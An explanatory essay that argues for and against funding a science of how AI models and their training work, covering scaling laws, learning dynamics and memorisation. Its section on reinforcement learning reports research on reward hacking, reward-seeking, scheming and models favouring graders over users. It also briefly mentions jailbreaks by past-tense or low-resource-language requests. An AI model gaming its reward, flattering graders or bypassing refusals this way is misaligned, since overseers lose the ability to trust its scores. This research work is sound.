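# The science of AI: the case for and against a funded research programme on how AI models work

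## What a science of AI would study, and how it differs from using AI in science

A science of AI is research that aims to explain and predict how AI models behave and how training produces that behaviour. It studies models and the process that creates them, roughly as a biologist studies an organism and its development. Public funders often confuse this with "AI for science", which means using AI to make discoveries in other fields, such as biology or physics. Proponents of a science of AI want money and institutions specifically for explaining AI models. Judging that request requires knowing what there is to explain, starting with how a model is made.

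### How training makes a model

Current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how strongly each part of one layer affects the next. Programmers don't choose the values of the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what determines them: the arrangement of the operations, the data, a measure of success on those data, and a rule for updating the weights.

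Before training, a program sets each weight at random, typically by drawing from a bell curve centred on zero, so the untrained network produces gibberish. The program then feeds in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Since the text contains the correct next token, the program can score the prediction. This score is called the loss, and for language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. The loss is about 4.6 if that probability was 1 in 100, and about 0.7 if it was 1 in 2.

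Calculus then yields, for every weight at once, the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The program moves each weight a small step the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the list of slopes, and $\eta$ for the step size, which engineers pick. A weight of 0.80 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.78. Real systems use refinements of this rule and apply it repeatedly to fresh data.

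This stage, pre-training, yields a model that is good at continuing text, and more training makes it useful to people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model with 32 billion weights, developed at the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used about 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024. The team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics and code, and another 100 billion to prepare it for long documents. Post-training took about nine more days. The team fine-tuned the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers, such as a correct solution to a maths problem, and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. The whole sequence took about 56 days and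 cost $2.75 million by the team's estimate, which excludes the research that went into developing the training method. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a leading commercial system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Such systems go through broadly the same stages.

### Why readable weights are not an explanation

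The people who train a model can record every weight, intermediate value and gradient at any step. Simon and colleagues count this as an advantage over most sciences, where researchers have to infer the governing equations from observation. They argue that training is hard to understand because it is complex. The effect of any one weight depends on the others, and nobody has found a simple description of the data that shaped the weights.

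Given a printout of a network's 32 billion numbers, a computer can calculate what the network will output for a given input. The printout doesn't explain why training produced those numbers, or show what the network would do with inputs that nobody has tried. Similarly, a list of the position and speed of every molecule in a room contains the temperature, in a sense, but someone first had to come up with the idea of temperature.

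It is also not obvious which parts of a network to study. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on what a science of AI would need, cite work by Tigges and colleagues that followed mechanisms inside language models during training and across model sizes. The broad mechanisms stayed the same, but the individual neurons (the network's smallest processing units) involved in them kept changing, so a neuron-by-neuron description could go out of date within a single training run.

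Developers can improve a model by trial and error, without explaining how it works. The Olmo team, for example, ran each post-training stage several times, with different step sizes and other settings, and kept what worked. This is a good way to get a better model, but it doesn't explain why a particular setting led to a particular score. Finding an explanation is even harder for people outside the companies, because developers keep much of the information about their most advanced models private.

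### Building, using and explaining

Three different activities go by the name of AI research. They differ in what counts as success.

Olmo 3 is an example of building better AI. Its makers wanted a stronger model, and they could tell from test scores whether they had one. The flagship version scored 96.2% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, up from 49.2% for the previous generation's model of the same size.

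Protein research is one example of using AI for discovery. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and two million researchers use it. More recent models design entirely new proteins. The UK Government's *AI for Science Strategy* presents this as part of a shift over three years from prediction to action, with uses from malaria research to possible treatments for Parkinson's disease. A biologist using such a model succeeds if the protein works in the laboratory, even if nobody knows how the model arrived at the design.

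The standard example of research that explains AI is the discovery of induction heads. Language models can pick up a pattern from a user's text without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described small components, called induction heads, that contribute to this ability. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it that time. Induction heads form abruptly, early in training, at about the same time as in-context learning improves. The finding did not improve any model or cure a disease, but it gave other researchers a claim to test, and they have since qualified it. Biderman and colleagues point to later work in which in-context learning faded after an early stage of training, and to evidence that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they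 have stored that task in their weights.

The same system can serve all three purposes. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained AlphaFold 2, under the name OpenFold, and examined predictions from copies of the weights saved during training. The network appeared to learn the dimensions of space one after another, and its early predictions resembled the best possible flattened version of the final structure. Flattened proteins are of no use to a biologist, but the pattern is a striking regularity for a science of AI. Biderman and colleagues list as an open problem whether existing theory about the order in which networks learn could have predicted it.

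### How official language blurs the difference

Funders have reasons to keep these activities together, and their terms reflect this. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) sets out a virtual institute called RAISE with two objectives. One is "AI in science", the uptake of AI across disciplines. The other is "science for AI", which the Commission defines as "promoting cutting-edge research in AI". The institute is to advance core AI capabilities through basic research, address AI's limitations, and help develop the next generation of systems, so this second objective differs from the science of AI despite the similar name.

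The plan does list "explainable" and "transparent" among the qualities that new systems should have, and work on the limits of AI could well include studies of why models fail. But a project to train a larger model and a project to find out how an existing one works would both qualify as "science for AI", and the definition reserves no share for the second kind. The research networks inside RAISE have the same gap. Each is to gather people who either work with AI in a particular discipline or advance AI capabilities, so someone who does neither and only wants to know how the models work would have to argue for a place. The Commission justifies the combination on the grounds that better AI will empower research in every field. That is a sensible reason to join building AI with using it, but it has little bearing on explaining how AI works.

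British practice is similar. Both objectives of the UK Government's strategy concern AI as a tool. Under one action in the strategy, a public unit for "metascience" has funded 18 early-career fellows to study how AI is changing research. This looks closer to a science of AI, but the fellows mainly study AI's effects on scientists and their methods, not the models themselves. In June 2026 the main public research funder, UKRI, announced two laboratories that will build AI, backed by £60 million. One will create open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways for AI to learn without vast central computing power. A separate UKRI call invites projects that use AI to work on research problems in science and engineering.

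### Where the idea comes from

In a prize lecture published in 1976, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed studying computing systems the way natural scientists study nature. They called the programmed machine "the organism we study" and regarded every new program as an experiment. They were confident that programs were not black boxes, because people had designed them and could look inside. In their view, nobody had to build a hundred copies of a theorem-proving program to show that it failed, because a few runs and a look at the code would reveal the flaw.

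That confidence depended on human design, but with a trained network, people design the training and the training produces the weights. The aim has changed too. Early researchers built programs largely to learn about intelligence, whereas researchers in a science of AI want to understand the model itself. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the earlier aim to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. On his reading, the organisers meant to test computer models of intelligent behaviour against their biological counterparts.

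*Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (Langley, 1988), an editorial in a machine learning journal, argued that most learning algorithms were too complex for formal analysis, so researchers should vary one condition at a time and measure the effect. It recommended "lesions", a neuroscience term for removing one component to see what the system loses. Langley held that other measures, such as how understandable the learned structures are, mattered only if performance also improved, a standard that suits people building systems. He also thought that researchers with full control over algorithm and data could usually do without repeated runs and statistical tests, except where something like the order of the examples varied at random. Random starting weights and random data order are now normal, and even broad findings can change with the seed, the number that fixes those random choices.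 Repeated runs are now commonly needed, but one more run may take two months on a thousand chips.

Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the 1956 workshop, was an insider who also complained that the field was not behaving like a science. At the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, he said that too many researchers published only their successes, and that AI could not become a science until they published their failures too.

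In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) took the opposite starting point to Newell and Simon. They observed that the code specifying a model and its training can be simple while the resulting model baffles even the scientists who made it, and that outsiders often see only inputs and outputs. They proposed studying machines as ethologists study animals, with randomised experiments, field observation and population statistics. They also noted that most of the people studying AI systems were the people who built them, few of whom had any training in the study of behaviour.

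### Questions at three levels

Rahwan and colleagues took their framework from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who held that a full account of an animal's behaviour covers its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. For birdsong, this means explaining what in the bird's body causes the song, how a young bird learns it, what it is for and how it evolved. In machines, function and evolution concern why some kinds of system spread and which past human decisions still shape them. These questions are as much about markets and institutions as about models. Most current proposals for a science of AI concentrate on mechanism and development, and ask questions at three levels.

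At the level of behaviour, researchers study what a model does, under which conditions, and how reliably. For in-context learning, they measure how much a model's guesses improve as the user supplies more examples, and on which kinds of task the improvement stops.

At the level of internal mechanism, researchers study how the model produces a behaviour. They look for the components that carry out a computation, then disable or alter them to see whether the behaviour changes. The induction head is one such component. This work is called interpretability.

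The third level is the learning process. Researchers ask when in training the ability appeared, what in the data or the update rule caused it, and whether a different training run would have produced it. For example, induction heads form abruptly, so researchers can ask what triggers the change and try to make it happen earlier or later.

Proponents disagree about whether to start with the trained model or the training process, and their choice of framework tends to follow from this. Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) want a discipline devoted to trained models. In *The Case for Model Science*, they borrow from the vision scientist David Marr, who asked what problem an information-processing system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. All three questions concern a system that already exists. Biderman and colleagues consider it more scientific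 to ask how the system came to be that way. They argue that an account of the training process applies to every model the process yields, while an account of one finished model may apply to that model alone. Simon and colleagues also favour studying training, but they see a division of labour, with a mathematical "learning mechanics" as the physics of neural networks and interpretability as their biology.

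### What would count as a good theory

Biderman and colleagues take their standard from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who named five criteria for a good theory in *The Essential Tension* (1977). They use six because they split his consistency criterion in two.

| Test | What it asks of a theory | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | Its predictions come true | A forecast made before a training run matches the finished model |
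| Internal consistency | Its claims do not contradict one another | An account that treats differences between seeds as noise does not rest on the quirks of one seed |
| External consistency | It fits other established theories | It agrees with what statisticians know about learning from samples |
| Scope | It reaches beyond the cases that prompted it | A result from small English-language models holds for larger ones and other languages |
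| Simplicity | It needs few independent assumptions | One principle covers several behaviours that now have separate explanations |
| Fruitfulness | It brings new phenomena or connections to light | It leads researchers to an effect inside models that nobody had looked for |

Most AI research would score badly on these tests, but it would be odd to call that a failure, because a typical paper presents a method and its benchmark results and contains no theory to grade. Biderman and colleagues say it makes little sense at present to judge the field's work this way, and they want to change the practice so that such judgements become reasonable.

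Researchers differ on how exact such a theory must be. Simon and colleagues insist on mathematics and unambiguous quantities. Biderman and colleagues would also accept looser principles that support reliable inference, citing a prediction by Darwin. In 1862 he examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Newell and Simon had also defended qualitative laws, with the example of the germ theory of disease, which has no equations and many exceptions but still helps doctors know what kind of cause to look for. Requiring equations would exclude a good deal of interpretability from the science of AI. The looser standard would include it but make it harder to tell when a claim has failed.

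### Prediction, explanation and control

People who say they want to "understand" AI may mean that they want to predict what a model will do, explain why it does it, or change what it does. These abilities often go together, but it is possible to have one without the others, and the clearest example in AI is the scaling law. A laboratory trains a series of small models, records the loss of each, fits a curve that relates loss to size, data and computing budget, and extends the curve to a far larger model. The forecast is usually good enough that companies plan expensive runs around it and treat a departure from the curve as a sign of trouble. However, the curve does not explain why loss falls at that rate. It also gives limited control. An engineer can use it to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data, but not to make the model less biased or less likely to repeat private text.

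People also often control things they cannot explain. Biecek and colleagues give the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for over seven decades before anyone knew how it worked. The equivalent in AI is to try training recipes until one yields the desired property. The researcher Ali Rahimi had this habit in mind when he compared machine learning to alchemy in 2017. An explanation does not always bring control, either. Many diseases still have poor treatments even though their mechanism is clear.

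Biderman and colleagues rank the practical abilities by difficulty. Researchers first learn to predict a model's properties from its training set-up, then to intervene when a run is heading towards a bad result, and eventually to design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they chose in advance. Biderman and colleagues treat these abilities as signs of understanding, not as its definition, because a fitted curve can predict and a lucky search can produce a design. They argue that theory is still needed because methods without it give little warning of where they will stop working, so success at one scale is a weak guide to the next. Their example is aviation. The Wright brothers worked from tables of lift and drag that they had measured in a wind tunnel, but flight became a predictable branch of engineering only once aerodynamic theory had caught up. A sceptic could reply that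 the Wrights' aeroplane flew without that theory.

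## The case for studying how training produces a model

Biderman and colleagues think that when a large model behaves badly, its developers look for further training that will suppress the behaviour and seldom ask how it arose. Simon and colleagues, who proposed a learning mechanics in April 2026, object instead that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error and make little use of theory in their daily work. Biderman and colleagues care most about behaviours that affect people, such as bias or the leaking of private text, while Simon and colleagues would first study whatever obeys a simple equation.

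### Patching the finished model

In 2022, users of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 noticed that prompts such as "CEO" produced mostly images of white men. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. In an older case, Google Photos labelled Black users as apes. After years of failed repairs, Google stopped the software from recognising any primates, and more than a decade later it still cannot recognise gorillas.

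Safety training has similar weaknesses. Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have got round the refusals by asking in the past tense or in a language for which little text exists. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals. Biderman and colleagues conclude that later training tends to cover up what earlier training built, and cite work in which biased internal representations survived long efforts to remove them.

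These cases show that patches fail, but not that studying training would have produced something better. One of the paper's own open problems suggests that such a result is still far off. Suppose a developer wants the share of women among the surgeons or plumbers an image model draws to match the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for that job. The problem is to work out what share of women the training pictures should contain. Using the target share does not work, and no known training method gives the right result.

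Success here would count as design, the hardest of the three abilities that Biderman and colleagues rank. Even intervention, the next hardest, requires researchers to know which events during training cause later ones. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly. They changed the timing of this event and confirmed that it causes a later jump in grammatical ability. A developer who knew as much about how models memorize private data could change the training text before the model memorized a sensitive passage.

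Studying a training run can also correct a mistaken view of the finished model. Some neurons respond to just one class of input, and researchers once hoped to use them to interpret networks. Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that such neurons harm a network's performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later showed that they are left over from early training. Researchers who looked only at the final weights would have had little reason to suspect this.

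### A mechanics of learning

Mechanics is the branch of physics that explains how forces move objects. In training, the moving object is the full list of weights, which researchers picture as a point on a landscape whose height is the loss. Gradients act as the force, pushing the point downhill until it settles somewhere low. Simon and colleagues want equations that describe coarse quantities accurately on average, rather than equations that track every weight. They offer five kinds of evidence that such equations exist.

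Some simplified networks have exact solutions. The smallest example multiplies its input by one weight $a$ and then by another weight $b$, and has to learn to multiply by a target number $s$. Its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are very small, the product $u = ab$ changes over time according to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

While $u$ is close to zero it hardly grows, because its growth rate contains $u$ as a factor. It then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. The wait before the rise is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns a pattern of twice the strength in about half the time. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, from suitable starting weights, the training of a large linear network splits into many independent equations of this kind, one for each pattern in the data, so the network learns the stronger patterns first.

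Language models are not linear, but they too seem to learn simple things first. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Michaelov and colleagues in which a model's early predictions matched the overall frequencies of words, then of word pairs, then of triples. This resemblance to linear models is encouraging for theorists. However, researchers have not yet unified their definitions of "simple", some of which are based on statistics of the data and others on how fast a function varies.

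Theorists also gather evidence by studying networks of infinite width, meaning networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Physicists derive the gas law in a similar way, by supposing that a container holds infinitely many molecules, and the law works for real containers. How an infinitely wide network behaves depends on how strongly theorists scale down its output. With mild scaling, each weight barely changes during training, although the output changes a great deal. The equations for such a network, called lazy, are easy to solve, but it never develops new internal features. With stronger scaling, the weights must change more and the network does develop features, so theorists call it rich.

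Both kinds of behaviour also occur in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly moved while the loss fell, but when they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used.

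Much of this work depends on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, the belief that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as the grid in a weather forecast approximates the continuous atmosphere. They say the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought some general benefit that nothing else could supply, beyond reducing the data, memory and computing needed.

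The rest of the evidence is closer to practice. Before a training run, engineers choose settings called hyperparameters, including the learning rate (the step size $\eta$ in the update rule) and the batch size (the number of examples used in each step). Theory has begun to explain how these two are linked. If an engineer doubles both and takes half as many steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. Some patterns also recur across very different systems. Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, and the internal representations of different models look alike on some measures. Finally, researchers have found short empirical laws, the best known of which is the scaling law.

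Simon and colleagues want the theory they expect from this research to have seven properties. It should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from a description of the training procedure and eventually derives anything it first had to assume. It should be mathematical, and predictive in a way that simple, repeatable measurements can check. It should be comprehensive enough to cover the course of training, the internal representations and the final weights together, but leave out most of the detail so that it remains usable. It should also be intuitive and useful. They hope it will remove much of the need to tune hyperparameters, help developers design datasets and give safety research firmer foundations. Finally, it should be humble about where it fails.

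No current result meets all seven criteria. The exactly solved networks are fundamental but very different from any commercial model. The scaling law is extremely useful, but researchers have not agreed on how to derive it.

### Forecasting the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory published the best-known version of the scaling law in 2022, after more than 400 training runs:

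$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss at the end of training, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because no one can guess every next word. The middle term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the last term is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

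The team used its results to plan a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the penalty for size is 406.4 divided by 4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the penalty for text is 0.163:

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

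DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights, 280 billion, but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The same sum for Gopher is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. The two models took similar amounts of computing, so a laboratory with that budget does better to train a smaller model on more text. The returns from adding text diminish quickly, since halving the penalty for limited text takes about twelve times as much of it.

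Later researchers could not reproduce these constants from the original data, but many studies find the same power-law form. The bigger problem for theory is that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponents. Some theorists look for an explanation in the data, such as the number of independent ways the examples vary or a power law among the skills the task requires. Others point to the network's design or the update rule. Simon and colleagues report that no framework can yet predict the exponents across realistic settings. A laboratory with a new design therefore has to train a new series of small models and fit the curve again.

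The loss is also an average over everything in the text, so it can hide sudden changes in particular skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the loss by type of example and found such breakthroughs even though the overall curve was smooth. Someone who forecasts the overall curve correctly may still be unable to predict when a model will gain a given skill.

### Why the loss surface stops getting sharper

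The low places in the loss landscape can be broad or narrow. Sharpness measures how strongly the surface curves upwards in the direction where it curves most. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives.) In 2021 Cohen and colleagues tracked sharpness while training three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using the whole collection to compute each step. The sharpness climbed at first, then hovered at or just above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. That is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 for 0.02.

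The 2 comes from the simplest valley there is, a parabola. Let the loss be $L(\theta) = \frac{s}{2}\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$, where $s$ is the sharpness. The slope is $s\theta$, so the update rule becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta s \theta_t = (1 - \eta s)\,\theta_t$$

Each step multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta s$. The weight approaches zero, the bottom of the valley, only if that factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $s$ must be less than $2/\eta$.

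With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight that starts at 1, a sharpness of 150 makes the factor $-0.5$, so the weight goes to $-0.5$, then 0.25, then $-0.125$. It overshoots zero at every step but lands closer to it. If the sharpness is 250, the factor is $-1.5$ and the weight goes to $-1.5$, then 2.25, then $-3.375$, landing farther from zero each time. At a sharpness of exactly 200, the weight alternates between 1 and $-1$ indefinitely.

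On a true parabola, then, a sharpness above the threshold would make training diverge. Real networks avoid this because the sharpness of their valleys varies from place to place. Suppose the sharpness depends on a second weight $\varphi$, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}s(\varphi)\theta^2$. The slope with respect to $\varphi$ is $\frac{1}{2}s'(\varphi)\theta^2$, and following it downhill always reduces $s$. This effect grows with the square of $\theta$, so it is negligible while $\theta$ stays near the bottom and strong once $\theta$ begins to swing. The swings move the network to a flatter region, where they die down. Ordinary training then sharpens the valley again, and the cycle keeps the sharpness near $2/\eta$. Damian and colleagues gave a general account of this mechanism in 2022, and quantitative predictions from this line of work closely match the paths of real networks.

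On this account, the learning rate sets the speed of training and also keeps the network out of regions where the loss curves too sharply. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature reproduces the training of realistic networks under several update rules. The hyperparameters set the form and strength of the penalty. Theorists have thus found a mechanism for an observed regularity, which they have not done for the scaling law.

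The account still has gaps. Developers of language models compute each training step from a random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset, and theorists have covered that case only in specialised settings. Theorists have also proved that sharpness rises in linear networks, but no one yet has a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic ones.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

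A company that can afford only one run of its largest model cannot try ten learning rates on it. It would rather find the best value on a small model and reuse it. But when networks are set up in the standard way, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so the small model's best value is too high for the large one.

The reason is a matter of addition. Consider one neuron inside the network, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

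$$h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Before training, the weights have random signs, so most of the terms in the sum $h$ cancel and it grows only with the square root of the width $n$. Engineers allow for this by starting with weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A training step, however, moves each weight in a direction that depends on the sign of its input, so all $n$ changes push $h$ the same way. Under the usual update rules for language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. If the inputs are around 1 in size, $h$ therefore changes by about $\eta n$. With a learning rate of 0.001, the change is about 1 for 1,000 inputs and about 10 for 10,000, which is enough to disrupt the rest of the network. Dividing this layer's learning rate by the width fixes the problem.

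Yang and Hu worked out how to do this for a whole network. They write each learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot n^{c}$$

where the engineer tunes $\eta_0$ and theory supplies the exponent $c$. For the neuron above, $c$ is $-1$. Other parts of the network have other exponents, and the starting weights have theirs. Yang and Hu asked which combinations give sensible training as the width goes to infinity. Every combination that neither blows up nor stalls makes the network either lazy or rich. Since a useful network has to learn features, they chose the rich kind, and the resulting recipe has the name maximal update parameterisation, or µP.

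Yang and colleagues trained transformers (the design behind current language models) of several widths on WikiText-2, a small collection of text. Under the standard set-up, the best learning rate fell as width increased. Under µP it stayed almost the same, so a developer can find the best rate on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use the same rate for a production model, if both are wide enough.

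µP is the best evidence that learning mechanics can be useful, because theorists derived the recipe from a limit that no real network reaches, and engineers save money with it. It leaves the choice of $\eta_0$ to trial and error, though on a model small enough for errors to be cheap. The theory also explains less than it might seem to. It concerns infinite width, whereas real networks are far narrower than their datasets are large, and nothing in the limit guarantees that the best settings stop changing at affordable widths. Later studies found that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as it widens and that these roughly govern the best settings, which goes some way towards an answer. Researchers have also extended the method from width to depth, the number of layers.

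### Memorisation in the Pythia models

Loss, sharpness and learning rates are easy to describe with equations. Biderman and colleagues want to describe a model's behaviour with equations too. Their best example is memorisation, where a model reproduces a passage of its training text word for word. Memorisation matters because the passage may be private or under copyright.

The evidence comes from Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for studies of this kind. Models of different sizes read the same text in the same order, and the group published checkpoints (copies of the weights) saved throughout training. Before looking, the Pythia team wrote down the hypothesis that a model would memorise more of the text it read late in training, since later updates would have had less opportunity to overwrite it.

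The first experiments did not show the effect the team expected. Memorised passages were spread roughly at random through the training order, and the team reported that order made no difference to memorisation.

Counting the passages that a finished model can recite is a crude method, however. A model may do well on a passage because the text is easy, or because the model has become better at language in general. Lesci and colleagues (2024) addressed this with difference-in-differences, a design from econometrics. They compared how much a model improved on passages it had just read with how much it improved, over the same stretch of training, on passages it had not yet reached. Subtracting the second improvement from the first gives the effect of reading the passage. By this measure, the order in which the model read the passages did matter. Kuditipudi and colleagues reached the same conclusion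 in 2026, and Biderman and colleagues report that the finding holds across models.

The hypothesis was on record before the first experiment, and the people who confirmed it had not proposed it. Both facts count against the suspicion that researchers changed the method until they got the answer they wanted, and that Stella Biderman, who led the Pythia project, is praising her own prediction.

How well a model memorises text depends on more than how late in training the text appears. Models seem to memorise text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training. They have more unused capacity before that, but very early on they may have learned too little language to store a whole sentence. They also gradually forget early text unless it appears again. Huang and colleagues found that a model needs to see a passage a fair number of times to truly memorise it, and that apparent memorisation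 after one reading often involves a template or common phrase that the model could have reconstructed. No theory yet combines these factors, so a developer who has to include sensitive text cannot calculate the safest point in training to do so.

Researchers also still cannot reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to do this using smaller, fully trained models and partly trained versions of the large model. The partly trained versions gave better forecasts, which supports the idea that the course of training carries information of its own, but the researchers judged the forecasts not good enough.

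### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

All of this concerns pre-training or something like it. Reinforcement learning poses a different problem, because it can strengthen any habit that leads to rewarded answers, including unintended ones. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), has changed its priorities because of this. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), tests of today's models cannot reveal what the next generation will do, so its first priority is now to find out how trends in training shape behaviour, and such tests come second.

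In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for studying how training changes a model's behaviour (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). A trait is any feature of that behaviour that can become more or less common during training, and the framework measures the separate pressures that raise or lower its frequency. The researchers wanted a common way to quantify arguments that people had so far made in words. The framework predicts that if developers make training more varied without using more computing power, strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward, will become more common.

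Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from the better-known reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by doing something its designers did not intend. It seeks reward when it reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. In a famous case of hacking, a program in a boat-racing game spun in circles to collect points, with no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, a model that would cheat on a programming test under a laxer grader might solve the problem honestly because it concludes that the actual grader would catch it.

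An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, shows in a toy model why variety could favour this trait. The model extends an equation from evolutionary biology. If $p$ is the share of attempts in which the AI reasons about reward, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the average rewards with and without such reasoning, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$$

The solution has the same S-shape as the two-weight network's learning curve. A rare habit with a small, steady advantage spreads slowly, then quickly, until it takes over.

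In the toy model, the advantage is not constant. Besides seeking reward, the AI can learn a local skill for each task, such as a trick that solves one type of puzzle. Both routes improve with use and eventually reach the same top score. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts ahead and the local trick improves slowly, or if it starts behind but improves fast enough to catch up. With many tasks, lessons from one carry over to others. Working out what a grader wants is much the same in mathematics as in programming, whereas a trick for one puzzle may be useless elsewhere. If reward-seeking carries over at least as well as local tricks, and helps a little on average, then enough variety makes it dominate even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments it needs, and a plot of the number needed against its initial rarity is close to a straight line on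 logarithmic scales.

This is a simulation, and some of its openly stated assumptions are unlikely. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that practising one approach never helps with the other. A reader of the post added that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, and there is nothing sinister about it. The argument that varied training favours general strategies therefore applies to good strategies as well as bad ones, and researchers need measurements to learn which a particular training run will favour.

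Van der Weij and colleagues have begun to supply that measurement, and have verified their framework empirically across several reinforcement-learning set-ups and models. But breaking down a past run is easier than forecasting a new one, and evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo and OpenAI published a test on checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. They used invented documents to teach each checkpoint that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, preferred different things. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, whose makers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the results don't contradict each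 other. The variety or amount of training could explain the difference, but that is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that the framework should replace with a forecast.

### What developers can forecast

Before a training run, developers can forecast the final loss from a scaling law and use µP to choose a near-optimal learning rate. Researchers have also successfully forecast scores on some benchmarks, though far from all.

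Other forecasts can be made once a training run is under way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. For each table of weights, the researchers isolated the largest component of the change, which amounts to one column of numbers multiplied by one row. These components alone recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. They also moved in nearly a straight line during training, so the researchers could stop early and extend the line. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The researchers first found the pattern in eight language models and seven training algorithms, and extended it to 13 models and ten algorithms in a later version of the paper.

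If the result holds in the largest runs, companies will save a lot of money. But it forecasts only reasoning scores. A model that had also begun to flatter its grader might score just as well, and the straight line would not show this.

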